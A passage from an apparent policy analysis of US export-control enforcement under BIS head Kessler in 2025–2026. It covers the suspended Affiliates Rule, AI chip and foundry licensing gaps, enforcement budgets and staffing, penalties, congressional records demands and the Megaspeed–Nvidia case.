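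Warren had suggested an even broader change, asking Kessler whether he would end the "whack-a-mole" approach to the Entity List, including by automatically covering all of a listed company's subsidiaries and affiliates. Kessler replied that he would review how BIS put the list together and consider ways to make it "a more effective enforcement tool". He also said he would consider adding companies, especially those related to ones already listed. When she asked whether he agreed that listed companies' use of aliases and go-betweens was a problem, he said only that he would review the issue.

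### The Affiliates Rule

Kessler's answer was vague, but BIS followed it with the Affiliates Rule, published on September 30, 2025, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies owned 50 percent or more by listed companies. Trump had withdrawn Heid's nomination less than three weeks earlier.

BIS suspended the rule for a year on November 10, as part of the trade truce that followed Trump's meeting with Xi.

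Feith, who had worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, told senators that the rule "made sense" because a restricted company should not be able to get around US controls by buying through a subsidiary. After Beijing threatened to retaliate, he said, the administration shelved the rule, "reopening a basic evasion pathway".

The threat was serious. China had responded to earlier US measures by cutting off supplies of rare-earth minerals and magnets, as Patel and colleagues noted, and American manufacturers depend on them. The rule also gave exporters more work. Checking a customer's name is easy, but tracing its owners through several layers of private companies can be slow and sometimes impossible. Kessler had told Warren that controls should not "unduly burden American innovators".

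The burden on exporters could justify clearer guidance or a longer transition, but it does not explain why BIS suspended the whole rule as part of a trade truce. Many companies already had to trace ownership to comply with Treasury sanctions. The threat of retaliation is a better argument for the suspension, though suspending the rule for that reason gives China a say in how the United States enforces its list.

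The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS extended it to January 10, 2027, in a notice signed by Kessler, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS gave no policy reason in the notice and did not consider the public comments on the rule, which it said it would take up in later rulemaking.

China made a matching move, extending its suspension of export controls on 16 US organizations for two months and citing the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It did the same for separate measures against 11 US organizations. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reported that the talks had taken place in New York and Washington in September. Heid's "simple fix" had become a subject of negotiation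 between the two governments.

Without the Affiliates Rule, BIS has to list subsidiaries one at a time, as Kessler had said he would consider doing. But Feith testified in June 2026 that additions to the Entity List that year were on track to be the fewest in a decade. He said dozens of factories reportedly making restricted chips for Huawei were obvious candidates for listing.

### AI chips for Chinese companies abroad

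The 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies' offices abroad is separate from the Affiliates Rule. It covers only advanced AI chips and applies whether or not the parent is on the Entity List. So while the Affiliates Rule was suspended, the Malaysian firm's supplier in the example would need a license to sell it Nvidia's best AI chips, but not ordinary chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed this requirement, and when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, it did not make clear that the older requirement still applied. BIS settled the question only on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Genuine data center operators that were otherwise following the rules could keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

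By then, Nvidia's best chips may have been reaching Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries for almost a year. Nobody has established how many chips reached them, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

The next day, Warren and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat on the Banking Committee, said in *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure* that the administration's failure to update its rules might have "inadvertently" helped China's military. They called on Lutnick to testify and said the Commerce Department could still close the loophole with "clear and comprehensive guidance". Moolenaar (2026) was more positive, saying the administration was "right to close this loophole".

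BIS held that there had been no loophole because the requirement had never lapsed. That may be legally correct, but a year of silence made it easier for exporters to believe otherwise.

The guidance also did not address foundries, the source of the chips in the Sophgo case. A week later, Banks and Kim asked Kessler to deal with Chinese subsidiaries that order custom chips from companies such as TSMC, the Miami Herald reported. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren explained that the Foundry Due Diligence Rule sets out when foundries should presume that a chip is covered by license requirements, but does not create those requirements. It had relied for that on the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS was no longer enforcing.

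Kessler had testified that month that a foundry supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would break US rules. Warren replied that Kessler had not confirmed whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide license requirement meant to catch such orders when they went through countries like Singapore or Malaysia. Alper reported that Moolenaar also pressed the administration on the foundry rule in August.

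The November 2026 rule that added license requirements for Singapore and Malaysia also tightened the foundry rule. The change left foundries fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer does not need a license, according to Morrison Foerster.

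## Did BIS get the resources and openness that senators asked about?

BIS gained enforcement posts after the 2025 hearings and imposed much larger penalties. But in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that his enforcement staff still had more cases than they could handle. By then several experienced officials had left, and export licenses were taking longer. Senators from both parties complained that they could not get answers from the Commerce Department, although Kessler had promised to comply with a law that gives some of them access to export license records.

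### What the nominees promised

All three nominees wanted tough enforcement, but none said how many people it would take.

At his hearing, Kessler said, "We need muscular enforcement of these rules to make them effective", according to the law firm Buchanan. His written answers to Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee, were less definite. She pointed out that BIS had only a handful of agents abroad and asked whether it needed more. Kessler promised to review the number and, if it was too low, to work with Congress on a solution. He also promised to review whether the bureau had enough staff and technical experts, but he did not say whether possible staff cuts concerned him, which Warren had asked in the same question.

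Heid said BIS should be "resourced adequately". He told lawmakers that it should wage a "continuous battle every single day" to keep restricted technology from China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Preparing for Tighter China Restrictions, Penalties as Questions Surround BIS Policy*.

Peters said he would enforce the controls "aggressively", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee Eyes Rigorous Enforcement of Export Controls*. He supported the administration's plan to hire more enforcement staff. He also said he would be happy to work with Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, on a bill Rounds had introduced to stop the smuggling of American AI chips to China.

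Democrats pressed Peters on particular cases. Kim asked whether BIS should go back to adding supporters of Russia's war effort to the Entity List. Peters replied that he would help nominate companies for the list and take that job "very seriously", but he would not prejudge any of them. Van Hollen asked whether he favored an intelligence assessment of G42, which was due to receive sensitive chips under Trump's deal with the United Arab Emirates. Peters said that was a decision for export administration, the same answer he had given Warren about safeguards in the Gulf.

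Peters promised in writing "vigorous and fair enforcement" and clear guidance for companies on the warning signs of diversion, Export Compliance Daily reported. He answered "Yes" when asked whether Huawei and SMIC had broken US law with their 7-nanometer chips, while Kessler had declined to prejudge the matter. But he repeated Kessler's answer on resources almost word for word. Warren had asked Kessler to report within 180 days on what BIS needed to catch violators, and both men said only that they would "welcome the opportunity to consult" with the committee.

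### More money for enforcement

In the first budget decision after Kessler's confirmation, on March 24, 2025, the White House budget office withheld $20 million in emergency funding that Congress had approved for BIS, about 10.5 percent of the bureau's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Susan Collins and Patty Murray, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee, challenged the administration's authority to accept only part of the emergency money in the law. Warren, Kim, Van Hollen and three other Democrats called the decision "illegal and reckless". Reports that spring of "proposed cuts" to BIS referred to this fiscal 2025 money, not to Trump's later budget requests.

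Those requests were for large increases. On June 12, the day of Peters's hearing, Kessler told a House subcommittee that Trump wanted $303 million for BIS in fiscal 2026, which he called the largest investment in the bureau's history. According to Axios, the money would pay for nearly 200 more enforcement agents in the United States, 18 more officers overseas, and $6 million for engineers and technical experts. Kessler had now answered most of Warren's questions about resources, well within 180 days, though he did so in the House rather than before her committee.

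A year later, Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* what resources the enforcement unit had in fiscal 2026 and what Trump wanted it to have in 2027.

| | Fiscal 2026 request | Fiscal 2026 level | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas officers | 30, up from 12 | 25 | 65 |
| Enforcement staff | Nearly 200 more agents | 299 positions | 669 positions |
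| Money | $303 million for all of BIS | $122 million for enforcement | $301 million for enforcement |

The two requests are almost the same size, but the first was for the whole bureau and the second was for enforcement alone. If both counts of overseas officers cover the same jobs, BIS roughly doubled the number of officers abroad and ended up five short of its goal. Some of the 299 positions may be vacant.

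Kessler said his enforcement officials were "overburdened" and had more work than their counterparts at similar agencies. He thought the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". He was arguing for a budget increase, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but others had already worried about resources. In April 2025 Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement under Biden, told Export Compliance Daily that he was more unsure whether BIS would have the resources to carry out the administration's policy than about the policy itself.

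In an August 2026 letter to BIS, the House Select Committee on China called the plans to expand enforcement "necessary and welcome". It is unclear whether Congress had approved the 2027 request by December.

### Departures and slower licenses

At a closed-door meeting in March 2025, Kessler told his staff that he wanted much more enforcement against China but warned of possible staff cuts. He urged officials to limit their conversations with exporters to pending license applications. Two employees told Export Compliance Daily that Trump's appointees were keeping career officials out of most detailed policy discussions. But some trade lawyers said they could still reach the bureau's staff without trouble.

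Several senior officials then left, as Freifeld and Shepardson (2026), in *Trump administration pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles, sources say*, reported:

- Matthew Borman, one of the most influential export control officials for decades, joined a law firm after the administration pushed him out in spring 2025.
- Dan Clutch, a former acting director of the Office of Export Enforcement, started at Caterpillar in August.
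- Kevin Kurland, who had held several senior posts in 28 years at BIS, left in December.
- Elizabeth Cannon resigned in January 2026 as head of the office that investigates risky foreign technology in US supply chains. People familiar with the matter said the administration had forced her out.

BIS said the changes in Cannon's office would "strengthen" it. In *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy*, Sherman (2026) saw them as part of a wider weakening of the government's defenses against Chinese technology. Kessler's record gives that view some support. He had told Warren that BIS should use the office's powers "aggressively", and complained that it had completed only one investigation since 2021. But two weeks before the news of Cannon's resignation, the Commerce Department withdrew a plan to restrict Chinese drones, and its plan for Chinese trucks was on hold. In July, Kessler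 said the office was concentrating on a Biden-era rule on connected cars and did not need a larger budget.

License delays began before Kessler took office. BIS paused licensing in February 2025, partly lifted the pause, then reinstated it in late March, two weeks after his confirmation. In a July 29, 2026, letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren wrote that the average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. BIS processed 30,500 applications in 2025, about 20 percent below its average for 2019–2023. Warren also cited reports that Kessler was causing delays by reviewing large amounts of paperwork himself, and that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely, despite a 90-day limit for deciding them or sending them to the president.

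Warren partly blamed staff losses, but her figure of roughly 20 percent was for the whole Commerce Department, so it does not show how many people BIS lost.

Slower licensing can also mean closer scrutiny. Kessler told the House that officials under Biden had been "rubber-stamping" licenses, even for sensitive technology. That could justify longer reviews of chip exports to China, but not leaving ordinary exporters without an answer for months. It also does not explain why BIS, which added 465 companies to the Entity List in 2023, had by Warren's account added none since October 9, 2025.

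### Larger penalties

Kessler's strongest claim to have kept his word is on enforcement. He told the House that BIS's monetary penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Besides the Applied Materials and Bosch settlements, he cited a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems, an American company, for illegally exporting chip design software.

Kessler also said that BIS agents had helped obtain an indictment of three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme to send servers containing advanced chips through Southeast Asia. That case is closer to senators' 2025 concerns than any of the three settlements because it involves physically smuggling chips. By November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip smuggling investigations under Trump, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026).

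However, a few large settlements can greatly change the annual total, and the date of a penalty or charge does not show which administration did the work. The two departments acknowledged that BIS opened the Megaspeed case, one of its most important chip cases, in 2024.

### Warren's demand for license records

Section 1761(h) of ECRA requires the Commerce Department to provide "[a]ny information obtained at any time" under the export regulations if the chairman or ranking member of the responsible committee asks for it. The provision is especially useful to a ranking member such as Warren, because license records are normally confidential and the minority party usually cannot issue a subpoena on its own.

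Before Kessler's confirmation, Warren asked him to commit to "timely and comprehensive" responses under this provision, though she cited the wrong section number. He cited the correct section and promised to comply with it, but did not repeat the words "timely" or "comprehensive". He also agreed to answer her other requests for information on time, "subject to practical constraints", and said he would not treat requests differently depending on who made them.

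In December 2025, Warren and Meeks asked the department to disclose any licenses for H200 sales to China and to brief them before approving sales, including on the chips' military potential, the South China Morning Post reported. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, raised the subject with Lutnick at a hearing in April 2026. In May, he asked Lutnick to tell him within a week how many H200s the department had licensed and how many had reached China (Coons, 2026). Kessler still gave no number in July, and the public got a total for approved chips only in November.

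Warren made her formal demand that July, as announced in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). It concerned the gap she saw in the Foundry Due Diligence Rule after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Her letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, set an August 7 deadline and asked for records dating from the May 2025 announcement, including:

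- letters telling companies whether they needed a license to send advanced AI chips to businesses with Chinese headquarters or parents
- letters telling foundries and chip packaging companies whether they needed a license under the foundry rule
- license applications and decisions under that rule
- foundries' quarterly reports and the forms they used to vet chip designers
- every draft of a guidance document that BIS posted on June 17, 2026.

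The June document did not address the foundry gap, but BIS first posted it under a filename beginning with "fdd", the initials of the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, and later renamed the file without explanation. This suggests that BIS considered addressing the foundry rule and then decided against it, which is presumably why Warren wanted the drafts.

They may also be the hardest records for her to get. License applications and foundry reports are clearly information that BIS "obtained", but it is less clear that the term covers drafts written by its own staff.

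Her July 29 letter added questions about staffing and licenses, with answers due by August 12. She asked how many employees had left since Trump took office and whether Kessler was personally reviewing license applications. She also requested the bureau's 2024 annual report to Congress, which she said ECRA required.

It is unclear whether BIS answered either letter. BIS tightened the foundry rule in November, but Warren cannot learn from the new rule how BIS applied the old one during the previous 18 months.

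### Cantwell and the Megaspeed case

Some Republicans also complained of being ignored. In October 2025, Tom Cotton of Arkansas asked Lutnick to investigate Megaspeed. His letter (Senator Cotton's office, 2025) cited a report that the company had near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and that US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. Cotton told the Wall Street Journal in November 2026 that Lutnick had ignored this and other warnings, according to *Top Republican Senator Says Lutnick Ignored His Warnings on AI Chips* (Faisal, 2026).

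Warren and Coons wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) on November 11 that Megaspeed had bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024. They cited reports that the Commerce Department had halted its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted Kessler. They also told the administration to preserve its records.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had for months wanted to restrict Megaspeed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Asked about the delay, he said "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, 2026).

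Maria Cantwell of Washington, the ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee, combined these complaints in a letter to Lutnick on November 16. According to the committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), she accused his department of resisting other agencies' efforts to restrict Megaspeed, suspending the investigation after Nvidia intervened, and refusing to stop Chinese companies from training AI models on American chips in other countries. The last charge was partly out of date because BIS had just issued its remote access rule, though it had taken a long time to do so.

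The joint statement on Megaspeed came out the same day and did not mention Cantwell. By the administration's account, BIS asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

A handover to prosecutors could explain why BIS stopped its own inquiry. But the departments did not say when the handover took place, whether Nvidia's contact with Kessler had affected it, or why Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List. Regulators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least June 2025.

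The department restricted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies a week after Cantwell's letter, according to International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026).

The criticism continued in December, when Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Kessler of helping Nvidia get around the controls and failing to act on suspected smuggling. The Commerce Department disputed this, citing the rise in penalties and charges against more than 300 people and five companies for export violations, according to International Business Times' *'The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts'* (2026). Those totals are evidence of active enforcement in general, but not of how Kessler handled Nvidia.

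At a Banking Committee hearing on December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China, but said Nvidia had complied with export controls. Warren said one of the main questions was "why our government let him" put national security at risk for profit (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee had authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Cantwell asked for her committee to join in questioning him.
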